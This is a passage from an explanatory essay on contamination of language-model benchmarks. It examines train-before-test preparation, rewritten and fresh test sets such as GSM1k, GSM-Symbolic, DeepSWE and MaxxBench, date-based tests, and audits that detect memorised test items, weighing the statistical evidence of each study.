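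The "natural" rate also needs a qualification because it comes from MBPP, whose tasks are so elementary that similar ones are very common. The researchers applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. With 125 mysteries duplicated at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. The experiment shows what would happen if mysteries like MuSR's were as common in training data as simple Python exercises are, so it isn't evidence that any published MuSR score is 10 points too high.

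### Why a very hard test can't rule out transfer

The claim that these gains are shallow depends on the related tests, and TrueDetective, the related test for MuSR, was too hard. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, while random guessing would score about 24%.

Suppose that solving a mystery takes a series of inferences, and that training raises a model's success rate on each inference from 60% to 70%. On easy mysteries that take three inferences, the share it solves rises from 22% (0.6³) to 34%. On hard mysteries that take ten, the share rises from 0.6% to 2.8%. If it guesses on the rest, its score on the hard test rises from 24.5% to 26.1%. The model's inferences improved equally in both cases, but the rise on the hard test is only half the standard error of 3.3 points reported for TrueDetective. We would therefore expect a flat score on TrueDetective whether or not the training transferred.

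The ZebraLogic comparison has a different problem, because ARC-Challenge tests school science and not logic puzzles. HumanEval is the only one of the three related tests that resembles its benchmark and is not too hard for the model. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The increase is about twice its standard error and is one of many comparisons, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests transfer. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and recommend using a related test on which the model scores well above chance.

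They also discuss a more basic objection, that developers may not need deep generalisation. If a developer trains a model on every common task, the model could still be useful for most work even if it handles only familiar kinds of problem. If gains are judged by whether they transfer to the uses a claim covers, this is a fair defence when those uses are as familiar as the test, but it doesn't support a claim about reasoning in general.

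### From small models to frontier systems

These results are hard to apply to the most capable models because Kocyigit and Yildirim's largest model had only 4 billion parameters and Spiesberger and colleagues' had 9 billion. Larger models remember more from each exposure, but they also train on more text, which gives them longer to forget. Bordt and colleagues estimated from published training settings that Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training. But Kocyigit and Yildirim's models also seemed to have forgotten the test questions, until further training brought the advantage back.

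The leaks in these experiments are also artificial. A popular benchmark question can appear on many websites in the training data, sometimes with discussion or in translation, and developers now deliberately produce large amounts of reworded text. Nobody has run these experiments with leaks of that kind at full scale. Evidence on reinforcement learning is also limited. Kocyigit and Yildirim made a single pass through a small set of school problems, and much longer training could make a leak matter more or less.

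The kind of task probably matters, too. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with how often related phrases occurred together in their training text. The match was closest for trivia questions. As the models grew, they relied more on these patterns for trivia but not for translation or reasoning. The study measured a correlation in ordinary training data rather than experimenting with leaked questions, but it suggests that an effect measured on one type of benchmark may not hold for another.

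Using these experiments to estimate how much contamination affected a particular frontier model would also require knowing how much test material was in its training data, which most developers don't publish. Outsiders have to look for contamination indirectly, or give every model the same preparation before testing so that differences in past exposure matter less.

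## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

To compare models that have practised for a benchmark to different degrees, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training them all on the same practice material before testing them.

They regard this practice as ordinary development, since users want a model that answers questions and doesn't just continue text. Some developers do it openly. The developers of Qwen and MAP-Neo put example instructions and replies into their pre-training text, and the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its text to look more like question answering. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking web documents by how similar they are to benchmark questions and keeping roughly the top tenth.

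Some models get more practice than others, so differences in their scores reflect practice as well as ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

Suppose the new model's ten-point lead on Sums-100 comes from training on 50,000 practice problems. The old model should catch up if it trains on the same problems. If the lead came from better pre-training instead, the new model should keep at least some of it even after the old model trains on those problems.

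### Fifty-six models before and after

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them at November 2023, because reports on models from about then onwards begin to mention practices like those above. To compare models trained with the same amount of computation, they fitted

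accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the score from guessing, C the pre-training compute (about 6 × parameters × training tokens), c the point on the log C scale at which accuracy starts to rise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

They then trained every model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. They also tried the prepared models on five harder benchmarks without changing the practice material. These are the gaps between newer and older models, in percentage points and ignoring sign:

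| Benchmark | Gap before preparation | Gap after preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Newer models significantly outperformed older ones on all seven benchmarks before preparation, but only on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 afterwards. The researchers report similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

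Fine-tuning copies of older models also recreated the gap. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When both groups then received the full preparation, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

The adjusted scores still rose steadily with compute, so the preparation hadn't simply brought every model to the same level. But newer models no longer had an advantage over older ones trained with the same compute. Users might also care about how much a model costs to run. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to train, but it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

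The GSM8K result is also hard to interpret because a model that trains on 600,000 mathematics problems probably learns some mathematics as well as the style of the test. If newer models led because their developers had used better mathematical material, older models could catch up by learning the same mathematics, and the original lead would still have been real. The estimate is imprecise too. In the paper's causal analysis, the GSM8K lead that test practice doesn't explain is estimated at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real lead of up to about six points.

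### Knowing an answer and choosing its letter

For MMLU, there is better evidence about what the newer models had learned. An evaluator can ask a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the usual MMLU format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In a cloze test, it sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation.

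Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), used cloze as their standard format, and in that format newer and older models differed by only 0.1 and 1.2 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. After every model practised on multiple-choice questions, the gaps shrank to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

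The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. When they turned MMLU into a cloze test, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised facts should have helped in either format, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for most of the lead. The newer models were mainly better at multiple choice. For the claim that they *know* more, the transfer ratio is at most about 0.8/6.8, or 0.12. This figure is rough because scores in the two formats aren't on quite the same scale.

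The two skills can also develop at different times within one model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked a model through pre-training and found that it was competent at completing factual statements by step 70,000, but not at answering multiple-choice questions about facts until step 99,000.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if models stay near chance up to a certain scale and then improve sharply. Emergence matters for forecasting, because tests of small models would give no warning of what larger ones can do.

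On MMLU, the older models began to beat chance at about 1.3 × 10²² floating-point operations of pre-training compute, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, which is about 23 times less compute and close to the scale of Pythia 410M. The relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of compute also fitted a straight line much better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

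An earlier explanation was that emergence comes from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. On MMLU, however, the jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. This suggests that many small models had relevant knowledge but couldn't yet use it in the test's format. Thresholds remain, since the smallest models still performed at chance, but small models that have practised the task may be more useful for predicting what larger models will do.

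### Agreement between rankings

Hardt's case for benchmarks depends on models ranking in the same order from one test to another, and differences in training data can change that order. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt asked whether equal preparation restores the agreement. They fine-tuned each of 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

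They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from a modest 0.55 to 0.84. A single factor, which tracks pre-training compute, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

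Fine-tuning seems to reveal a difference that already existed between the models, rather than create this agreement by making them alike. To check this, the researchers measured how well the base models, before fine-tuning, predicted new text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. The resulting rankings agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ of 0.78).

Much of the agreement, though, comes from large models beating small ones, which most buyers could predict without a benchmark. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, equal preparation raised the average τ only from 0.19 to 0.28. At 0.28, two benchmarks rank a random pair of models the same way 64% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Equal preparation therefore helps only a little in choosing between models of similar size.

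The choice of benchmarks may inflate the averages slightly. Zhang and colleagues dropped one benchmark because its original ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others, which they attributed to an unusual prompt. They dropped five more because many models didn't improve on them with fine-tuning. The rise in τ is probably more trustworthy than its final level, since both averages use the same 24 benchmarks.

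### Potential and delivered performance

Zhang and colleagues say that scores after equal preparation measure a model's potential, while ordinary scores measure its readiness for use. They recommend reporting both.

Suppose a company wants to sort customer complaints. Model A sorts 80% correctly as delivered and 84% after training on the company's old complaints. Model B sorts 72% as delivered and 90% after the same training. The company should choose B if it will do the training and A if it won't.

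Someone who uses a chatbot as it comes needs the delivered score. The practice the developer gave the model is part of the product, and a score that subtracted it would describe a model the user doesn't have. A researcher comparing two ways of pre-training usually needs the potential, because whoever uses the method later can add the practice separately. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that training models on a task before testing them could also be useful for safety. Anyone who can download a model can also train it, so a low delivered score on a dangerous task is only weak reassurance that the model is safe.

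Preparation can make a large difference in specialised fields. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a benchmark of clinical cases on which base models did badly. They report that, after preparation, a model reached an accuracy comparable to that of human doctors. This is encouraging for a hospital that intends to train a model, but it would be a mistake to expect the same accuracy from the untrained one.

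### Which preparation, and how much

Equal preparation removes an earlier advantage only if practice has diminishing returns and every model gets enough of it to reach the plateau. Too little practice with ten-option questions may explain some of the gap that remained on MMLU Pro, which uses that format, since most of the practice questions had four options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test questions to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

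The same data can also suit some models better than others. Several models, including Llama 3 8B, got worse with the standard training settings, so the researchers adjusted those models less at each training step. In a separate check, they used the newer models' best settings on MMLU, and the result did not change.

Wang and Heckel show that the choice of data can matter a great deal. They fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. They also point out that the practice set for MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension, although MMLU tests knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are less concerned about this mismatch, because their practice questions also closed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag. Matching the format seems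 to be enough for multiple choice, but performance on long mathematical solutions probably depends more on what the model practises on.

Wang and Heckel's alternative first trains the model by reinforcement learning on only one question with a known answer. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions repeatedly, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. Changing the first question moved MATH500 accuracy by less than 1%. When they prepared models on half the benchmark questions, accuracy was almost the same on the other half, so the models weren't just fitting particular questions.

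Wang and Heckel used this method to re-examine models that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the original papers, these models scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Wang and Heckel prepared all the models the same way, the lead nearly vanished. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task.

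That conclusion may go too far. The preparation is reinforcement learning, the same kind of training that produced many of the gains in question. The base model's recovery could mean that a short course of such training achieves about as much on these tests as a longer one, rather than that the training taught nothing. Models that score equally on competition mathematics may still differ in other kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead, so the preparation doesn't erase every difference.

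### Closed models and agents

Outsiders can't easily fine-tune some commercial models. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is the providers' fault, which is fair but doesn't help anyone who has to compare those models now. A weaker substitute is to put five solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't require access to the model's parameters. In their study, this raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61, a bit over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

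Even with access, the method takes a lot of computing time. The first study used about 10,000 hours on high-end processors to fine-tune its models and about 400 to test them. Many newer benchmarks also come without training data.

Equal preparation is harder still to arrange for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, and neither of the two original studies included them. Developers certainly train agents on the kind of work that benchmarks test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers compared these tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to look for overlap. Such a check can find copied or paraphrased test items, but it isn't meant to prevent training on the same kind of work.

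To prepare agents equally, an evaluator would need a shared set of practice tasks with working files, tools and scorers, and enough compute for long attempts. The evaluator would also have to choose a harness, which might give an advantage to models trained with a similar one. Majority voting is also harder to apply to agents, because two agents can repair the same program in different ways and both be right.

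## Rewritten and newly made tests

An evaluator who can't give every model the same preparation can change the test instead. A model should do about as well on new questions as on the old ones if it can do the task, but worse if it memorised the old ones.

These tests have two main designs. A fresh test is built the same way as the original, so for Sums-100, people would follow the original instructions to write another hundred problems of the same kinds. An altered test keeps the old problems but changes something in each. For example, if the baker fills 16 trays instead of 14, the right answer changes from 73 to 97, and a model that still gives the old answer gets no mark.

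### What a lower score can mean

Memorisation is only one reason a score may fall on a rewritten or new test. The new items may be harder, even if their writers tried to match the old ones. They may also use a format that the model handles badly, or contain ambiguities or errors in the answer key that nobody has had time to find.

The fall may also be due to chance. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem, the difference between its scores on two separate sets of 100 has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 6.5 points. A ten-point fall on a second Sums-100 would therefore be weak evidence of any cause other than chance.

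Luck affects scores on rewritten tests less than on newly made ones, because each rewritten problem is based on an original and shares most of its difficulty. But editing a polished problem can easily make it more awkward and seldom makes it easier.

A score that holds up on a fresh test doesn't prove real improvement either, because the fresh test can miss the effects of targeted training, as the parallel form did in Koretz's district.

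### The remade ImageNet test

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers had compared their models on the same test photographs for years, so the models may have come to fit those photographs in particular. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, using other photographs from the same website, Flickr.

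Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the old one, but the models ranked in largely the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If the progress had come from years of reusing the old test, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones.

How far accuracy fell depended heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs. Paid workers judged whether each photograph showed what its label named, and the researchers matched the old and new sets on the share of workers who agreed. When they instead chose the photographs with the most agreement, accuracy was about two points higher than on the old test.

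Even the matched version was harder than intended. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the measured agreement was noisy because only a handful of workers had judged each photograph. The new candidates were worse on average than ImageNet's, so a new photograph with 70% agreement was more likely to be a poor one that had scored high by chance. This is the regressional effect again, this time in how a test was made. After correcting for it, Engstrom and colleagues were left with about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall unexplained.

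### Gaps and slopes

The ImageNet study answers two questions that people often run together. One is whether the old scores were too high. The other is whether the *gains* on the old test were real. To answer the second, an evaluator plots each model's score on the new test against its score on the old one and fits a line:

new score = a + b × old score

The slope b is the share of a difference on the old test that carries over to the new one. Here are two invented sets of results, in per cent:

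| Old test | New test, case A | New test, case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 38 | 50 |
| 60 | 48 | 54 |
| 70 | 58 | 58 |
| 80 | 68 | 62 |

The model that scored 70 loses 12 points in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from its gap alone. In case A the slope is 1. Every old score was 12 points above the new one, perhaps because the new test is harder or because a leak helped all the models equally, but all of the gains carried over. In case B the slope is 0.4, so 60% of each gain disappeared, as we would expect if better-scoring models got more of their score from something specific to the old test.

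The slope can also be distorted because scores near 100% have little room to rise. A model that halves its errors from 10% to 5% on an easy test and from 20% to 10% on a harder one shows a slope of 2. This may partly explain why Recht and colleagues found a slope of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures on which the best models already made few mistakes. Plotting the scores on a scale that stretches both ends reduces the problem.

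Luck in the old scores has the opposite effect:

measured slope = true slope × Var(true old scores) / (Var(true old scores) + Var(error))

If error accounts for a fifth of the variation, a true slope of 1 looks like 0.8, and an evaluator could mistake noise for score inflation.

A slope is also an average over many models, most of which differ greatly in size, so it can be close to 1 even when one developer's latest release is far below the line. For a claim about that release, the relevant figure is its gain on the new test divided by its gain on the old one. This is the transfer ratio, with the new test standing in for the uses that the claim covers.

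### New school mathematics problems

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI applied the fresh-test design to language models in 2024. They had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model, and called the set GSM1k. They matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answer, and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. They withheld the new problems at first so that developers couldn't train on them.

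The largest drops in the published version of the study were about 8 points. Each set has more than 1,000 problems, so the standard error of a difference is under two points, and chance doesn't explain drops that large. Models of nearly every size in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no sign of overfitting.

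Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. The correlation was only moderate, so exposure to the exact problems probably wasn't the only cause. Even the models with the largest gaps could solve many problems they couldn't have seen, so an inflated score didn't mean that the model lacked the ability. These results are for models from 2024, and newer models need to be tested separately.

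### Changing the numbers and the wording

Later in 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. On this benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, most of the roughly 25 models scored lower than on the original problems, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another. The researchers took both results as signs that the models matched familiar patterns instead of reasoning.

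In a 2025 critique, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied that much of this could be chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart. For most models, the average fall was also too small to distinguish from chance. The critics added that the templates tended to produce larger numbers than the original problems. Harder arithmetic would lower most models' scores together, so this explanation is consistent with many models falling.

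Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to some problems a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%, too much to be explained by chance. But a model can be easily distracted without having memorised anything, so the drop is better evidence that the models were fragile than that their GSM8K scores were contaminated.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways, once as a paraphrase and once with the key people or things described indirectly instead of named. They tested six older models on the originals and both rewrites. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

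Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Four models did worse on the paraphrases, by 6 to 14 points, and two did better. GPT-4o improved most, by almost 9 points, but it had written the paraphrases and may have put them in terms that suited it. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although DeepSeek had reported about 91% for it on the full benchmark. A fault in how the evaluation processed its answers seems more likely than a gap in its knowledge.

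The study gives no error bars, though each score has a standard error of up to 5 points. Its tables are also inconsistent on the indirect versions, where scores fall by an average of 7.0 points in the breakdown by model and 11.5 in the breakdown by subject. In any case, an indirect description adds a step to the question, because the reader first has to work out what it refers to.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for the opposite sign of contamination, higher scores on altered questions. In the control condition, one copy of a model passes the full question to a second copy, which answers it. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each delete part of the question, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their combined output. Song and colleagues argue that on a clean benchmark, the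 damaged questions shouldn't consistently produce better answers than the complete ones. On 100 multiple-choice questions, several models did better with the damaged versions, which the researchers attribute to fragments that prompt recall of memorized test material.

That explanation is possible, but the answering copy may also benefit from seeing a problem restated several times. With 100 questions, some of the noisy conditions will also score above the control by chance. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret a lower score on rewritten questions as a sign of memorisation, while Song and colleagues interpret a higher score as a sign of it. Neither result is strong evidence without a control that shows how rewriting affects a model that never saw the originals.

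### Programming tasks written from scratch

Programming benchmarks particularly need new items because the best-known ones use tasks from public code. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, a benchmark maker finds an old fix in a project's history, restores the code to its state before the fix and asks an agent to make the change again. The agent succeeds if its code passes the tests that came with the fix. The discussion of the fix and often the exact solution are already on the web.

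Some of those tests check details that the task never mentions. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, models that saw a problem in training are more likely to pass because they have the missing information. OpenAI asked for new, uncontaminated tests and recommended SWE-bench Pro in the meantime, but that benchmark's public tasks also come from old code changes.

Epoch AI describes DeepSWE, a benchmark from the training-data company Datacurve, as 113 long programming tasks in 91 active open-source projects and five languages. Datacurve wrote every task from scratch instead of using old code changes, and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Agents work without internet access, and a hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves. Each model attempts the whole set four times, and its score, called pass@1, is the share of attempts that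 succeed.

In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), an engineer at Datacurve, says that the benchmark's task authors are often maintainers of the projects concerned, so they know what a realistic change looks like. He also reports that DeepSWE separates models whose scores on SWE-bench Pro are close together. That makes it more useful for choosing a model, but it isn't evidence that contamination caused the close scores, because harder tasks can also spread scores out.

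DeepSWE's tasks seem much harder than SWE-bench Pro's. Its reference solutions average 668 lines of code, against about 120 for SWE-bench Pro, and its instructions are about half as long. Its checking programs also accept solutions that SWE-bench Pro's might reject for using a different internal structure. DeepSWE is therefore a new test, but it isn't fresh in the strict sense because nobody built it to match an older benchmark. If a model scores 80% on some older test and 50% on DeepSWE, the 30-point gap has no specific meaning. Shi acknowledges that the tasks include too little bug-finding and reorganising of existing code, so the benchmark doesn't cover all of programming.

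### MaxxBench

Once a new test is published, later models can train on it. Datacurve has released DeepSWE's tasks and reference solutions, so models trained afterwards may have seen them or practised on close imitations. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

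*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two recent models, using the same harness for both versions of the tasks:

| Model | 89 original tasks | 89 altered tasks | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Chance probably doesn't explain either fall. The replication used four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. Even if repeated attempts at a task always gave the same result, the standard errors would be only 6 or 7 points, and pairing the original and altered tasks should reduce them further.

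A more serious problem is that the two scores can't be used to tell whether the altered tasks are as hard as the originals. If each alteration added one requirement, and an agent overlooked it 18% of the time whether or not it knew the original task, DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to about 62% (75.8 × 0.82), and Kimi's from 83.8% to about 69%. Those are almost exactly the observed results, so overlooked requirements could explain the drops without any memorisation. In the attempts that Shi's team examined, Claude models did leave out part of a multi-part request about two times in three.

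A model that predates DeepSWE would provide a control, since it can't have learned the original tasks:

effect of familiarity = (fall for the recent model) − (fall for the older model)

If an older model of similar strength also lost 13 points, the alterations made the tasks harder and familiarity explains little. If it lost only 3, harder tasks would not explain most of the recent model's drop. An evaluator could also run the original tests on the failed solutions. A solution that meets an old requirement that the altered task dropped would suggest that the agent was repeating what it had learned.

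*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* concludes that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. It also reports signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro recalls hidden test rules from another benchmark. These signs make overfitting more plausible for that model, but they don't show that it trained on DeepSWE.

The results are even weaker evidence about gains. Kimi led DeepSeek by 8.0 points on the original tasks and by 5.5 on the altered ones, so about 69% of its lead carried over. But the 5.5-point lead has a standard error of at least 5 points, so all of the original lead may have carried over, or almost none of it. Estimating a slope would require results from many more models, and judging one developer's progress would require results from both the old and new versions of its model.

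### Tests with dates

Some benchmarks keep adding items and record when each one first appeared. A model can't have trained on a problem that nobody had published by its training cutoff, the date at which its data ends. If contamination raised its scores, accuracy should drop for problems from after that date. In the simplest form, an evaluator fits

chance of solving a problem from date t = a + b × t + δ × (1 if t is after the cutoff, otherwise 0)

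where b captures any steady change in difficulty and δ is the break.

LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests. DeepSeek's models did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode published from September 2023 onward, around the time their training data ended. Their results on problems from the other contest sites changed much more smoothly over time. A general increase in difficulty wouldn't produce that contrast, although a change at LeetCode itself could.

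Comparing models with different cutoffs helps rule that out. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 60% to 45% after its cutoff, while a second model, whose data extends a year further, falls from 62% to 58% on the same problems. The later problems seem to be about 4 points harder, so contamination could explain the other 11 points of the first model's fall.

Another check is whether models do better on problems that appear more often online. In 2023 Manley Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely to solve a programming problem the more often it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only if the problem dated from before the models' training cutoff. If popular problems were simply easier, the pattern should also have held for later ones.

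Real breaks are less clear than the formula implies. Solutions and discussions accumulate for months after a problem appears, so training data usually contains less about recent problems than about old ones, and accuracy may decline gradually for problems published closer to the cutoff. Developers may also use later material in fine-tuning than in pre-training. A recent contest problem can be a semantic duplicate that presents an old idea in new words. The absence of a break doesn't rule out targeted training.

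To check a claimed gain, the evaluator can test both the old and the new model on problems published after the later of their two training cutoffs. Suppose the new model leads by 12 points on all the problems and by 7 on the newer ones. If the two groups of problems are equally hard, 7 of the 12 points don't depend on having seen the problems. Each new model has a later cutoff, so fewer suitable problems remain after every release. A benchmark that adds 20 problems a month needs five months to collect another hundred.

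## Audits of training data, model output and test quality

Fresh and altered tests reveal contamination only through lower scores, which can have other causes. An auditor can instead look for the test items in the training data or the model's output. The test also needs checking, because a model can do the task properly and still fail a faulty item.

### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes its training data, an auditor can search it for runs of consecutive words that also appear in the test items. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI ran this kind of search on GPT-3's training data in 2020 and flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. In every match they inspected by hand, the training data contained the passage but not the question or its answer, so the model could not have recalled the answer.

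These searches depend on exact wording, so they miss most semantic duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues found. A genuine match shows only that the item was in the training data, and the model may have forgotten it since, as Bordt and colleagues' models did.

Some researchers also compare test tasks' overlap with training data to models' results on those tasks. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP by Riddell, Ni and Cohan. Models did better on the tasks most similar to their pre-training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32–62.5%. Part of these gaps is probably due to difficulty, since elementary tasks are easier and more common online.

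### Measuring how familiar the text is

If the training data is private, an auditor has to examine the model instead. A language model gives every token a probability, and its loss on a text is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens. Text that the model has trained on tends to have a lower loss. In 2023 Tianwen Wei and colleagues used this to look for leaks of GSM8K, by having GPT-4 write new problems in the same style and computing

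Δ = loss on the test items − loss on the new items

A value well below zero suggests that the model has seen the test. It could also mean that GPT-4's problems are worded less predictably than the test's, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cautions that low loss does not necessarily mean memorisation. The method can miss leaks from reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own replies and so may not make the question text more probable.

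Identifying which individual questions leaked is harder. If 140 of MMLU's 14,042 questions leaked, a detector that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean questions would flag 84 leaked questions and 695 clean ones. Only about 11% of the flagged questions would have leaked.

Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 with a known rate of false alarms. A benchmark's makers publish its items in some order, which usually has no meaning. A model that has never seen the file shouldn't find that order more probable than a random one. If an auditor tries m random orders and k of them are at least as probable as the published one, then

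p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

An auditor can test for a leak by checking whether the model gives the benchmark's published item order a higher probability than random orders. If the published order is more probable than each of 99 random orders, the p-value is 0.01. The test will miss a leak if the items reached the training data separately or in a different order. The auditor also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

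Another approach is to give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it writes the second half. But the first half may be enough to guess the rest. For example, if a baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 of them, the question is probably how many are left.

### Getting a model to write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checks whether a model has memorised a benchmark without showing it any part of the questions it might reproduce. The researchers give a base model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation. They then switch off the signals that normally end the reply, so the model keeps writing until it reaches a length limit. A base model will usually make up more questions in the same format, but if it has memorised the test, it may write out other test questions instead.

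In this audit, an item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing. For HumanEval, the model has to write the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count. Anything already in the prompt is excluded.

They tested four public base models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu on 20 benchmarks. These are some of the shares of test items that leaked, in per cent:

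| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
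| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

ERNIE's results are hard to explain without exposure to the tests. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it wrote 15 more in the order of the test set, and 14 matched completely. The order suggests that the training data included OpenBookQA's own file, not just scattered posts about individual questions. On HumanEval, ERNIE also reproduced the misspelling "examble".

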